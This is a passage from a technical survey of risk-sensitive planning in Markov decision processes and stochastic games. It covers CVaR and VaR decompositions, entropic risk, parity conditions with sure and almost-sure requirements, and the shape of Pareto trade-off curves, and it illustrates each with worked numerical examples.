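The error comes from the order of the choices. If the opponent put all the probability on A, the risk level there would rise to 1, and the dynamic program would have the controller gamble, for an expectation of 40. To avoid this, the opponent puts only 60% on A, and the dynamic program returns 4. But the opponent is only a device for calculating the CVaR, so a real controller never sees its move and has to choose an action in A beforehand. If the controller takes 0 there, the opponent can put all the probability on A without causing it to gamble.

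Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to how strategies are evaluated. The dynamic program gives the correct CVaR of a strategy whose actions do not depend on the risk level. If the actions do depend on it, the calculated value can be too high, and maximising that value may then select a strategy because of the error. The value is correct exactly when every history can be assigned a risk level such that the levels fit both the true worst runs and the strategy's actions. In the example, the true worst half consists of all the runs through A, so the level at A would have to be 1. The strategy gambles at that level, but these runs come from a strategy that takes 0.

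Godbout and Durand also prove that no improved algorithm can produce a single strategy for all risk levels. In a version of the example with three actions in the critical state, initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in that state, but each requires a different action. They recommend computing a separate strategy for each risk level of interest. Their analysis covers only finite horizons and strategies without randomisation.

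### Tracking the reward instead

An older remedy is sound. It uses a third way of writing CVaR, in terms of a target $z$:

$$\text{CVaR}_p(X) = \max_z \left( z - \frac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X,\, 0)\big] \right).$$

For a fixed $z$, the planner only has to minimise the expected shortfall below $z$. This is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the reward so far, as with the budgets for deadlines. The planner then searches for the best $z$. The order of choosing $z$ and the strategy does not matter because both choices are maximisations.

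In Hau and colleagues' example with $p = 1/2$ and $z = 10$, the expected shortfall is 5 if the controller takes 0 in A and 12 if it gambles. The controller therefore takes 0, and the formula gives $10 - 5/0.5 = 0$, the correct value. The target makes up for the missing information about B because it is the amount a run has to earn to stay out of the tail.

The drawback, as with those budgets, is the size of the enlarged model. The planner must also repeat the search for every $p$.

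A similar method works for quantiles. In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) maximise the VaR of a total reward over a fixed number of steps by repeatedly minimising a probability.

1. Compute the quantile $\lambda$ of the current strategy.
2. Find the strategy with the lowest probability of earning $\lambda$ or less, using the amount still missing as part of the state.
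3. If this probability is below $p$, the new strategy has a higher quantile, so return to step 1 with it. Otherwise, the current strategy is optimal.

Suppose the controller in the example wants the best 30% quantile and begins by taking 0 in A. This strategy has a quantile of 0 and earns 0 or less on half of all runs. The gamble earns 0 or less on only 20% of runs, which is below 30%, and raises the quantile to 10. Every strategy earns 10 or less on at least 70% of runs, so the method stops. The gamble is optimal for the quantile even though its worst 30% of runs average −30, compared with 0 for the safe action.

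Hau and colleagues prove that tracking the risk level also works for VaR. CVaR is the worst result over all the opponent's moves, but VaR is the best result over all ways of dividing the permitted probability among the next states. The planner therefore again has two maximisations, which it can do in either order.

### Measures that allow step-by-step planning

A planner can also keep ordinary dynamic programming by changing the risk measure, for example to a nested CVaR, which is applied at every step to the next reward plus the value of the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the difference in terms of the opponent. For the CVaR of a whole run, the factors by which the opponent raises the probabilities along the run may multiply to at most $1/p$. In the nested version, this limit applies to each step separately, so the opponent's choices in different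 states are independent and dynamic programming works.

The nested value, however, depends on when uncertainty is resolved as well as on the final payoffs. Suppose a strategy pays 100 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. If a single draw decides the outcome, the 50% CVaR is 50. If two fair coins tossed one after the other decide it, with 0 only if both land tails, the nested value is 0. This is because the value after a first tails is 0, the average of the worst half of the remaining outcomes, and a first tails is itself the worst half of the outcomes of the first toss. With ten fair coins, the nested 50% CVaR can depend entirely on a single sequence of tosses that has probability 1/1,024.

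The entropic risk measure avoids this problem. For $\theta > 0$, it is

$$\text{ERM}_\theta(X) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\theta X}\right].$$

The measure's exponential gives large losses heavy weight. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, rewards already earned multiply every option by the same factor. What would have happened in other branches adds the same amount to every option. Neither changes which option is best, so applying the measure at each step gives the same value as applying it once to the total reward.

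Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, only entropic risk combines this consistency over time with a value that depends solely on the distribution of the payoff. Entropic risk tends to the expectation as $\theta$ approaches 0 and to the essential infimum as $\theta$ grows. The essential infimum is the worst case, ignoring runs of total probability zero. These two limits are the only coherent measures with both properties. A measure is coherent if it satisfies these conditions: higher payoffs never lower the value, adding a constant to the payoff adds it to the value, averaging payoffs within each run gives a value no lower than the average of their separate values, and multiplying all payoffs by a positive factor multiplies the value by the same factor.

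Entropic risk violates the last condition, so changing the units of reward can reverse a controller's choice, which never happens with CVaR. With $\theta = 0.1$, the gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 has a value of 8.4, so the controller prefers it to a certain 5. If all payoffs are ten times as large, the gamble's value is only 23, and the controller takes the certain 50.

Ordinary dynamic programming fails even for entropic risk when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the controller applies the risk measure to the expected return, which varies across the possible models. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of these returns and never prefer lower ones, dynamic programming works only for the best and worst cases.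 If the probabilities are drawn anew at every step, it also works for the expectation.

### Bad runs and bad days

For long-run problems, "the worst 5%" can refer to runs or to single steps. In the constructed example from the section on long-run averages, a controller that always takes the risky action has a mean payoff of 3.4 with probability one, so the CVaR of its mean payoff is 3.4 at every level. But the worst 5% of its single steps have a payoff of −3, compared with 1 for the safe action, so always taking the safe action maximizes the CVaR of single-step payoffs at that level.

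In general, a run's mean payoff is risky only if chance or the controller can lead the run to components with different averages. If all the states form one end component, limiting the CVaR of the mean payoff therefore does not lower the best expected mean payoff the controller can achieve.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study the version for single periods, minimising the mean cost of the most expensive periods once the system has reached a steady state. With a fixed cost threshold, this would be an ordinary average-cost problem. But the right threshold is the quantile of the costs under the controller's strategy, so it changes with the strategy.

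Their method learns the threshold, the values of the actions and the strategy together from one continuous run, without knowing the probabilities. To find the 95% quantile, for example, it raises its estimate by 0.95 of a small step after a cost above the estimate and lowers it by 0.05 of a step otherwise. These changes balance when the cost exceeds the estimate in one period out of twenty. The strategy changes more slowly, so that the estimate has time to adjust.

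In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, Wang and colleagues' method came closer on average to the best CVaR than an earlier learning method did. They proved convergence only to a locally optimal strategy, and only once the learner is close enough to one.

They point out that the criterion also ignores whether bad periods are spread out or clustered. A machine that breaks down for one day in every twenty has the same long-run CVaR as one that runs for 380 days and then stands still for 20. The window mean payoffs described earlier can distinguish these machines, because the average over a window of a few days can recover from one lost day but not from 20 in a row.

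## Logical requirements that must never fail

The guarantees in the previous sections bound quantities such as travel time or average reward. Many requirements for machines and software are instead logical, such as "every request is eventually answered" or "the system crashes only finitely often", and each run either satisfies them or does not. Among the policies that satisfy such a requirement on every run, a planner may want the one with the lowest expected cost or the best chance of satisfying a second requirement.

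### Parity conditions

Parity conditions are a standard way to encode such requirements. Each state has a whole-number priority, and a run satisfies the condition if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

Suppose a server must eventually answer every request. We can assign priority 0 to its idle state, priority 1 to the state in which a request is waiting, and priority 2 to the state in which the server answers.

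| Long-run behaviour | Priorities that keep recurring | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Requests stop after the last answer | 0 | satisfied |
| Requests keep coming and the server answers each one | 1 and 2 | satisfied |
| One request waits forever | 1 | violated |

A higher priority overrides all lower ones. If crashes have priority 3, a run with infinitely many crashes violates the condition, no matter how many requests the server answers.

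A Büchi condition is the special case with priorities 1 and 2, and it requires the run to visit certain states infinitely often. A coBüchi condition is the special case with priorities 0 and 1, and it allows the run to visit certain states only finitely often.

If an opponent picks the random outcomes, the planner faces a parity game. Like mean-payoff games, parity games are in NP and coNP, and both players have optimal memoryless strategies. Neither a parity condition nor a mean payoff depends on any finite part of a run. But a controller can make up for low rewards with high ones later, whereas if a run may visit a state only finitely often, visiting it infinitely often violates the condition regardless of what else the run does.

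### The lowest cost under a parity condition

*Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) studies how to minimize expected long-run cost per step using only strategies that satisfy a parity condition on every run. We can read its first example as a machine that must pass an inspection infinitely often. Running the machine costs 1 per step, and each inspection succeeds with probability 1/2. The controller can also switch permanently to a mode that costs 10 per step and needs no inspections.

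With finite memory, the expected cost is 10. The controller has to switch after some bounded number of consecutive failures to be safe on the run where every inspection fails, and a streak of that length eventually occurs with probability one.

With unbounded memory, the controller can become more patient over time. In round $i$, it runs the machine for $2^i$ steps and then tries up to $M + i$ inspections. If all of them fail, it switches, and otherwise it starts the next round. The chance that it ever switches is at most

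$$2^{-(M+1)} + 2^{-(M+2)} + \dots = 2^{-M}.$$

On all other runs, the share of time spent on inspections tends to zero and the average cost is 1. The expected cost is therefore at most $1 + 9 \cdot 2^{-M}$, or about 1.009 for $M = 10$. No strategy achieves an expected cost of exactly 1, because the controller must eventually switch if every inspection fails, and it reaches that point with positive probability.

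Limiting the controller to finite memory may make little difference in practice, as with the losing components discussed earlier. A controller that switches after 40 failures in a row makes about two trillion inspections, on average, before it switches.

Almagor and colleagues find the lowest cost in the general case by using good end components, which are end components whose highest priority is even. If a strategy satisfies the condition on every run, its runs settle in such components with probability one.

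1. Remove all states from which the controller cannot win the parity game.
2. Find the maximal good components. If the highest priority in an end component is odd, delete the states with that priority and those from which the controller might be unable to avoid them, then search the rest again.
3. Give every state in a good component the lowest expected cost that is possible inside that component. Give all other states a cost higher than any in the model.
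4. Minimise the expected long-run cost of the modified MDP.

Inside a good component, the controller alternates between the lowest-cost strategy and a search for a state with the highest priority, as with the machine's inspections. If a search takes too long, the controller stops searching and plays a winning strategy for the parity game forever.

A finite-memory controller needs a super-good component, which takes the place of the winning end component in mean-payoff problems. From each state of the component, the controller has a finite-memory strategy that stays inside and reaches, with probability one, an even priority higher than every odd priority in the component. Any run that never reaches such a priority must still satisfy the parity condition. The controller can then play the lowest-cost strategy for $K$ steps, use the finite-memory strategy to search for such a priority, and repeat.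 The search has no time limit and never ends on some runs, whereas a repair in the mean-payoff case had a fixed length $L$.

Almagor and colleagues test whether a component is super-good with a modified game. Before each random move, the opponent decides whether it or the controller picks the outcome. If the opponent picks infinitely many outcomes, the controller only has to satisfy the parity condition. If the opponent eventually leaves every choice to the controller, the controller must reach the high even priority. This test works because a finite-memory controller needs only a bounded number of helpful outcomes in a row, and such a run eventually occurs with probability one.

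The problem is in NP and coNP for both finite and infinite memory, and everything except solving games takes polynomial time. If the parity condition only has to hold with probability one, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and good components are enough even for finite memory.

One application is a controller that should read its sensors as rarely as possible. In an example by Almagor and colleagues, the controller may leave its output on forever, provided that its input is on infinitely often. Once it turns the output off, it must read the input at every step and copy it. Suppose the input is on or off with equal probability at each step. A finite-memory controller has to turn the output off after some bounded number of steps without seeing the input on, so its long-run average is one reading per step. With unbounded memory, the controller can read the input for $10i$ steps in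 round $i$ and, if it sees the input on, stop reading for $2^i$ steps. The chance that it ever goes through a round's readings without seeing the input on is about 1 in 1,000, and otherwise its long-run average is zero readings per step.

### A second requirement with a stated probability

Berthon, Randour and Raskin (2017), in *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the expected cost with a second parity condition. The first condition must hold on every run, and the second must hold with at least a given probability.

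We can think of the paper's opening example as a help desk. An automatic reply solves a customer's problem with probability 1/2 per attempt, and a human operator always solves it. The desk must solve infinitely many problems on every run, and it should, with probability one, call the operator only finitely often.

The controller can try the automatic reply up to $i$ times for the $i$-th problem and call the operator if every attempt fails. The expected number of calls is at most $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, so with probability one it makes only finitely many calls. On the run where every automatic reply fails, the operator solves every problem, so the first condition still holds. A controller with finite memory has to call the operator after some bounded number of failures, so it makes infinitely many calls with probability one and meets the second condition with probability zero.

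If the operator takes over permanently once called, a single call violates the second condition. The controller can allow $M + i$ attempts for the $i$-th problem, so that with probability at least $1 - 2^{-M}$ it never calls the operator. It can make this probability arbitrarily close to one, but not equal to one.

Two further kinds of component correspond to these two versions.

| Component | What the controller can do there | What it can achieve | Memory |
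|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Satisfy the sure condition, possibly by leaving; the highest priority is even | Expected cost close to the component's best | unbounded |
| Super-good | Reach a high even priority with probability one and satisfy the sure condition on all other runs, without leaving | The same | finite |
| Very good | Satisfy the sure condition, possibly by leaving; satisfy both conditions with probability one by staying | Second condition with probability close to one | unbounded |
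| Ultra-good | The same as in a super-good component; also satisfy both conditions with probability one by staying | Second condition with probability one | unbounded |

In an ultra-good component, the controller plays the strategy that satisfies both conditions with probability one, in longer and longer phases. If a phase ends without visiting a high enough even priority of the first condition, the controller makes a repair by playing the super-good strategy until it visits such a priority. The phases are long enough that the $i$-th ends in a repair with probability at most $2^{-i}$. With probability one, repairs therefore eventually stop and the second condition holds. On a run with infinitely many repairs, the first condition still holds because each completed repair visits a high enough even priority. These repairs have to stop eventually, whereas repairs for a mean payoff may go on forever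 if they are rare enough.

This also determines which probabilities the controller can achieve. After the planner has removed the states from which the controller cannot guarantee the first condition, let $v$ be the highest probability of reaching a very good component. The controller can achieve every probability below $v$. It can achieve $v$ itself if and only if some strategy satisfies the first condition on every run and reaches an ultra-good component with probability $v$.

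To check for such a strategy, the planner keeps only actions that do not lower the chance of reaching an ultra-good component and deletes states that cannot lead to one. It then determines whether the controller can reach such a component with probability one using the remaining states and actions, while satisfying the first condition on every run.

All these problems are in NP and coNP and at least as hard as parity games. If the second requirement is only to reach a target state, finite memory suffices.

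### Combining many requirements

In *Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Berthon, Guha and Raskin (2020) allow any number of parity conditions. The planner can require each condition to hold either on every run, with probability one, with positive probability, or on at least one possible run. The last two differ because a possible run can have probability zero. The planner can also combine these requirements with "and", "or" and "not".

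Such combinations may require randomisation as well as unbounded memory. As in the earlier coin-toss examples, the controller may have to choose at random between two exits, because one condition holds only after the first exit and the other only after the second.

| Combination | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Joined by "and", none sure | polynomial time |
| Joined by "and", one sure | in NP and coNP, at least as hard as parity games |
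| Joined by "and", several sure | coNP-hard, and solvable in polynomial time with access to answers for NP problems |
| Any use of "and", "or" and "not" | NP-hard and coNP-hard, and in the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which is NP with access to answers for NP problems |

The combined problem with one sure condition can be solved in quasipolynomial time using algorithms for parity games that already existed in 2020. Several sure conditions make the problem harder, as several guaranteed mean payoffs do, because the controller must satisfy all of them against the same opponent.

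With several sure conditions, the controller needs to reach a high even priority for each one. Berthon and colleagues test one condition at a time, which avoids the exponential time needed to check every combination of priorities. This works because the controller can look for the priorities one after another. Each search satisfies all the sure conditions on every run, so they hold even if a search never ends.

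### When an opponent and chance are both present

A stochastic game is an MDP with extra states where a real opponent moves. A sure requirement must hold whatever the opponent and chance do. An almost-sure requirement must hold with probability one against every strategy of the opponent.

End components no longer work in such games, because an opponent may avoid a certain state or leave the region.

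Earlier work had shown that combining one sure and one almost-sure parity condition is coNP-complete in stochastic games, and that the opponent needs no memory. The known algorithm tried each of the opponent's exponentially many memoryless strategies and solved the resulting MDP. It could decide whether the controller wins, but did not give the controller a single strategy that works against all of the opponent's strategies.

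*Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, January 2026) gives a recursive algorithm that also constructs the strategy. The controller mostly follows memoryless strategies that satisfy both conditions with probability one. Because exceptional runs could still violate the first condition, it sometimes has to switch to a strategy that satisfies that condition on every run but may violate the second. Unbounded counters make these switches so rare that the runs violating the second condition have total probability zero.

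The algorithm can still take exponential time. But if the number of priorities in one of the two conditions is fixed, the problem is in NP and coNP, and if both are fixed, it is in P. The answer depends only on which random moves are possible, not on their probabilities.

Doyen and Guha also show how much memory the controller needs in special cases.

- If the sure condition is a coBüchi condition, a memoryless strategy is enough.
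- If the almost-sure condition is a Büchi condition, finite memory is enough.
- If the sure condition is a Büchi condition and the almost-sure one a coBüchi condition, as at the help desk, the controller may need unbounded memory.

*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, February 2026) considers simpler goals in more complicated combinations. The goals are to reach certain states or never to leave a set of states. Each has to hold with probability one or with positive probability, but none has to hold surely.

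They ask which of these games are determined, meaning that one of the two players has a single strategy that wins against every strategy of the other. In a small constructed example that is not determined, a fair coin decides which player moves, and that player then goes left or right, ending the game. The controller wins if both players have a positive probability of going left, or if neither has. Neither player has a strategy that always wins, because the opponent can do the opposite of any strategy the controller fixes, and the controller can copy any strategy the opponent fixes. Neither can respond during play, because only one of them moves on any run.

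Graf and colleagues prove that games are determined if the goals are joined only by "and" or only by "or". Games that mix the two are also determined if all goals must hold with probability one, or all with positive probability. Deciding who wins is then PSPACE-complete. This settles the complexity of rational verification for such goals. In rational verification, a group tries to punish a member who deviates from an agreed plan.

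Formulas that combine "and", "or" and both kinds of probability can lead to undetermined games, as in the example. Deciding whether the controller has a winning strategy is then hard for NEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. For one class of these formulas, Graf and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough and that the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. It is still unknown whether any algorithm can decide the general case.

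### Reached or only approached

The results for MDPs show when a controller can achieve the best probability of satisfying a second parity condition and when it can only approach it. In November 2026, Yamauchi and Tei answered the same question for deterministic controllers with finite memory in stochastic games.

In a variant of their coin game, the controller may try any number of times but must not go on forever. At each try, the opponent can either make the controller toss a coin or let it win at once. The controller can only approach a winning probability of one if the opponent always chooses the coin, but reaches it at the first try if the opponent always lets it win. Because the best value is one in both cases, a planner who simplifies a game by fixing one optimal strategy for the opponent may get the right value but wrongly conclude that the controller can reach it.

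Yamauchi and Tei prove that the opponent has a memoryless strategy that preserves both the value and whether it is reached, from every state where the controller can meet the sure requirement. They also give a test for whether the value is reached. With both players restricted to moves that leave the value unchanged, the controller must be able to satisfy the sure requirement on every run and, with probability one, settle where its payoff is at least as high as the value of every state it keeps visiting. The payoff is 1 if the second requirement holds and 0 otherwise. In the coin game, the value before each toss is 1 but giving up gives a payoff of 0, so the controller would have to win with probability one, which the sure requirement prevents.

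The complexity depends on what the planner wants to know. The results below apply to requirements written as lists of rules of the form "if this happens infinitely often, so does that". Such lists can express every parity condition.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can the controller guarantee a given probability? | coNP-complete |
| Can it reach its best probability, if the planner does not know what that is? | complete for polynomial time with access to answers for NP problems |
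| What exactly is the best probability? | complete for the corresponding class of computations |

The second question is harder than the first unless NP equals coNP, because the answer can depend on how two unknown values compare. Suppose the opponent first picks one of two branches. In one, the controller succeeds with probability 6/128. In the other, its success probability gets closer to some value $r$ with more tries but never reaches it. If $r$ is 5/128, the controller can approach but never reach its best guarantee of 5/128. If $r$ is 7/128, enough tries raise its success probability in that branch above 6/128, so it reaches its best guarantee of 6/128.

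When a finite controller can reach the optimum, Yamauchi and Tei bound the number of memory values it needs by

$$2^{O(n \log (n+1))} \cdot Q\,(1 + \log R).$$

Here $n$ is the number of states from which the controller can meet the sure requirement, $Q$ is the product of the denominators of the probabilities in the random states among them, and $R$ is a common denominator of the rewards. With ten random states and probabilities in thousandths, $Q$ can be as large as $10^{30}$. For any fixed $n$ of at least 6, there are games in which the controller needs memory that grows this way with $Q$ and $R$. The best possible dependence on $n$ is unknown.

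Restricting strategies to finite memory can also lower the optimum itself, as in the help desk example, where it falls from 1 to 0. Doyen and Guha list as an open problem how to satisfy one parity condition surely and a second with an arbitrary probability in stochastic games. Yamauchi and Tei solve this problem for deterministic finite controllers, but it remains open for unrestricted strategies.

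## What the trade-off curves look like

The algorithms so far take the thresholds as input. A designer who can still choose them needs to know how much expected payoff each level of guarantee gives up. We can plot this trade-off as a set of points whose coordinates are the values of interest, such as a guarantee and an expected payoff. The achievable set contains every point that some strategy matches or exceeds in all coordinates. Its Pareto frontier consists of the points that no strategy can improve in one coordinate without a loss in another. The shape of the frontier depends largely on how randomising affects each coordinate.

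### Mixing averages and mixing worst cases

A controller can mix two strategies by picking one at random at the start and following it throughout. Each expected payoff of the mixture is a weighted average of the two strategies' expected payoffs, so the controller can reach every point on the line segment between them by changing the probabilities. The achievable set for expected payoffs is therefore convex, meaning it contains the segment between any two of its points.

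*Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) gives the example of a commuter during a rail strike who wants both a high probability of arriving within 40 units of time and a short average journey. The probability is also an expected value, of a payoff that is 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. Without randomising, the commuter cannot have both a probability above 90% of arriving on time and an average journey below 27. Choosing at random between always taking the train and giving up on it after two attempts achieves both.

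Worst cases differ, because the worst run of a mixture of two policies is the worse of their two worst runs. If the original commuter from the first section tosses a coin to choose between the car and the train with the bicycle in reserve, the mean is about 35 minutes and the slowest run takes 71. The car alone has the same slowest run and a lower mean of 33 minutes.

More elaborate randomising does not help either. Main and Randour's proofs use the fact that a controller could make all its random choices before the run starts. Each possible set of choices gives a pure strategy that takes only actions the original strategy might take, so it keeps the original's sure guarantees. The original's expected payoff is an average over these pure strategies, so at least one of them has an expected payoff at least as high. Randomising therefore cannot fill the gaps in the set of (guarantee, expectation)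 pairs for a single payoff, and the set's frontier can be a staircase.

With several expected rewards and a fixed guarantee, the set of achievable expectations is still convex, because if several strategies all meet the guarantee, so does picking one of them at random before the run starts. The same is true for logical requirements. Combining strategies within a run can endanger these requirements, which is what Berthon and colleagues warn about when they discuss mixing strategies.

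### Steps under a deadline

With a deadline, a step occurs when another gamble fits within the limit. Take the earlier game in which the controller can repeat a gamble that costs 2 and succeeds half the time, now with a sure route that costs 20. A limit of $20 + 2k$ leaves room for $k$ gambles, and the lowest average cost is

$$4 + \frac{16}{2^k}.$$

Limits of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 give averages of 20, 12, 8, 6 and 5. The curve has infinitely many steps, each half as high as the one before. Raising the limit from 20 to 22 lowers the average by 8, but raising it from 22 to 23 leaves it unchanged.

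The steps do not always get smaller. The commuter's curve has a long stretch with almost no gain, then a large drop when the car becomes safe.

If all weights are positive whole numbers, the budget method can compute the whole curve with no more work than the largest limit alone requires. The planner pairs each state with the remaining budget instead of the cost so far. The best average from the starting state at each budget then gives one point on the curve.

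### Steps in the mean payoff

A winning end component contributes a rectangle to the achievable set. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) notes that the controller can combine any guarantee below the best worst-case value with any expectation below the best expected value. The frontier can therefore drop only when a stricter guarantee means that all or part of a component is no longer winning, or that the controller can no longer enter it safely.

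In a model with $n$ states and whole-number weights, the value of a mean-payoff game is a fraction with a denominator of at most $n$, the length of the longest possible cycle, so steps can occur only at such fractions. Any two different fractions of this form are more than $1/n^2$ apart, so the planner can find the exact edge of a step by bisection. With 100 states and weights between −10 and 10, this takes about 18 rounds. As the guarantee rises, each step removes states or splits a winning component, so the number of steps is at most a small multiple of $n$.

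Giving the controller memory can move a step in the trade-off curve or remove it. In an earlier example, three numbers determine the whole curve. The controller plays rounds that average 1.6 per time step but could lose 2 per time step, and it can leave at any time for a component with a reward of −1 per time step.

| Kind of guarantee | Guarantees that allow an average of 1.6, or close to it | Guarantees that force it down to −1 |
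|---|---|---|
| Sure, finite memory | below −2 | from −2 to just below −1 |
| Sure, unbounded memory | below −1 | none |
| Almost sure | below 1.6 | none |

The staircase also requires the guarantee and the expectation to be about the same reward. In the task system, the guarantee limits time and the expectation is about energy. For any time limit $\mu$ between 8 and 45, the expected energy can come arbitrarily close to $15 - 0.3(\mu - 5)$, so raising the limit by one unit saves 0.3 units of energy. The curve slopes because the controller can divide its time between the two configurations in any proportion on every run.

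### Choosing a guarantee

*Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) describes a worst-case threshold that every run must meet, but that is lower than the best level the controller could guarantee. The designer chooses how much lower.

To decide how strict a guarantee to require, the designer can first compute the best expected reward under the strictest feasible guarantee and under no guarantee. If the two values are equal, the strictest guarantee doesn't lower the expected reward. Otherwise, the designer can try a guarantee halfway between them and repeat the process on each half whose ends have different values. A half whose ends have the same value can be skipped, because the best expected reward never rises as the guarantee tightens and so must be constant between them. This method is better than testing a slightly weaker guarantee, which on a staircase curve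 nearly always gives no gain, even if a slightly larger change would help a lot.

Once the designer knows the steps, only their corners are worth considering, because at any other point the designer could promise a stricter limit with the same average. In the example with gambles, a designer who planned to promise a limit of 25 could promise 24 instead.

A limit set exactly at a corner leaves no slack, however. If the gamble's true weight is 2.1 instead of 2, a limit of 22 rules it out, and the average rises from 12 to 20. A designer who is unsure of the weights should therefore add a margin to the limit, even though the curve shows no benefit.

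### Probabilities can be traded smoothly

If the guarantee only has to hold with a stated probability, the frontier has steps as the payoff threshold varies and slopes as the required probability varies. In the earlier example, the controller can stay and earn 2 per step, or leave and earn 10 or 0 per step with equal probability. The table shows the best expected mean payoff for several requirements.

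| Required probability | Threshold of 0 | Threshold above 0, up to 2 | Threshold above 2, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 5 | 3.5 | impossible |
| 100% | 5 | 2 | impossible |

The expectation in the middle column falls in a straight line because mixing averages the expectation and the probability of meeting a fixed threshold in the same way. Along a row, the expectation changes only when the threshold passes a payoff that some component can provide.

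Randomising can change conditional value-at-risk gradually, but Křetínský and Meggendorfer showed that a mixture may have a lower value than the average of its parts' values, so this measure fits neither pattern.

### Approximating the frontier

With several rewards, the frontier may have too many corners to list. An $\varepsilon$-approximation is a finite list of achievable points such that, for every achievable point, some point on the list is at least as good in every coordinate up to an error of $\varepsilon$.

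Chatterjee and colleagues compute an $\varepsilon$-approximate trade-off curve for expected mean payoffs under joint and conjunctive probability requirements. They turn the required expectations in their linear program into variables and apply a general method for linear programs with several objectives. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and in $1/\varepsilon$, but exponential in the number of rewards.

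A simple method shows where the exponent comes from. The planner lays a grid over the required values of all but one of the expectations, then solves a linear program at each grid point to maximise the remaining one. If each expectation ranges from 0 to 1 and the grid spacing is 0.01, this takes about 100 linear programs for two rewards, 10,000 for three and a million for four.

Brázdil and colleagues had proved a similar bound for expectations alone, with a running time that also depends polynomially on the largest reward. They show that every point on the frontier for expectations alone is achievable, whereas a controller with a sure guarantee can often only approach its frontier. They can compute the frontier for expectations exactly in exponential time, and check in polynomial time whether a given point lies on it. The check maximises the sum of the expectations while keeping each at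 least as high as at the point. An achievable point is on the frontier if and only if this maximum is no higher than the point's own sum.

Chatterjee and colleagues add that the planner can use the same method to approximate the trade-off for the required probabilities or the payoff thresholds. This works for the probabilities, but apparently not for the thresholds. In the commitment constraints, each threshold multiplies unknown frequencies, so the program is no longer linear once the threshold is a variable. The table above shows that no linear program in these coordinates could work. With a required probability of 75%, thresholds of 0 and 2 allow expectations of 5 and 3.5, but a threshold of 1 allows only 3.5, not the 4.25 halfway between. The planner can instead solve a separate problem for each threshold of interest. With one reward, the only thresholds worth trying are the best averages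 of the end components.

### How many strategies to mix

Strategies from the flow equations may randomise many times during a run. Drawing a single pure strategy at the start would be easier to implement and explain, but it seems much weaker. Reproducing a controller that tosses a coin at every step would require drawing from uncountably many pure strategies, infinitely many of which need infinite memory.

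Main and Randour prove that, for very general payoffs, a few pure strategies are enough if only the expected payoffs matter.

- If every payoff has a finite expectation under every strategy, a mixture of finitely many pure strategies can match the expected payoffs of any strategy exactly.
- If the expectations are always well defined but may be infinite, such mixtures can approximate them as closely as desired. For an infinite expectation, this means exceeding any given number.
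- With $d$ payoffs, any finite mixture can be reduced to at most $d + 1$ of its strategies with the same expected payoffs, or to at most $d$ with expected payoffs at least as high.

The first result covers all bounded payoffs, including probabilities, discounted sums and mean payoffs. The total cost of reaching a target, with non-negative weights, may fall under the second result, because a run that never reaches the target has infinite cost. If a total can be $+\infty$ on some runs and $-\infty$ on others, its expectation may be undefined, and neither result applies.

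The numbers of strategies in the third result come from geometry. With two payoffs, the payoff pairs achievable by mixing finitely many strategies form a polygon, and each corner is the payoff pair of a single strategy. Any point in the polygon lies in a triangle formed by three corners, so mixing three strategies is enough to reach it. If we move the point up and to the right until it reaches the edge, both payoffs improve, and the new point lies between two corners, so it needs only two strategies.

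Probabilities count as payoffs here, so if each of $n$ rewards has a required expectation and its own probability requirement, there are $2n$ payoffs. A mixture of at most $2n$ pure strategies is therefore enough, although Chatterjee and colleagues' linear program has $2^n$ classes of runs. The theorem does not limit how much memory those strategies need.

Main and Randour also show how exact mixing can fail. A controller earns 1 at every step until it decides to move to a target. The two payoffs are the probability of reaching the target and the expected total reward. A pure strategy that moves after $r$ steps gets $(1, r)$, and one that never moves gets $(0, \infty)$. A randomised controller can wait $2^r$ steps with probability $1/2^{r+1}$, for $r = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. It reaches the target with probability one, and its expected reward is

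$$\sum_{r \ge 0} \frac{2^r}{2^{r+1}} = \frac12 + \frac12 + \frac12 + \dots = \infty.$$

No finite mixture gets $(1, \infty)$. If the mixture includes the strategy that never moves, the probability of reaching the target is below 1, and otherwise the expected reward is finite. But the controller can get $(1, M)$ for any whole number $M$ by waiting $M$ steps.

### Thresholds or weights

A planner can also give each aim a weight and maximise the weighted sum, instead of setting a threshold for one aim. If the achievable set is convex with finitely many corners, every corner on the frontier is the best point for some choice of positive weights. No choice of weights singles out a point between corners. For example, if the frontier is the line segment from (5, 15) to (15, 5), equal weights make all its points equally good, and any other weights select one of the ends. A planner who wants (10, 10)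 has to use thresholds.

When there are infinitely many corners, weights can miss a corner too. In an example by Main and Randour, the controller collects the second reward for $r$ steps and then switches to the first for good. The first reward has a discount factor of 3/4 and the second 1/2, so the payoffs are

$$\left(1 + 4\left(\tfrac34\right)^r,\; 2 - 2\left(\tfrac12\right)^r\right).$$

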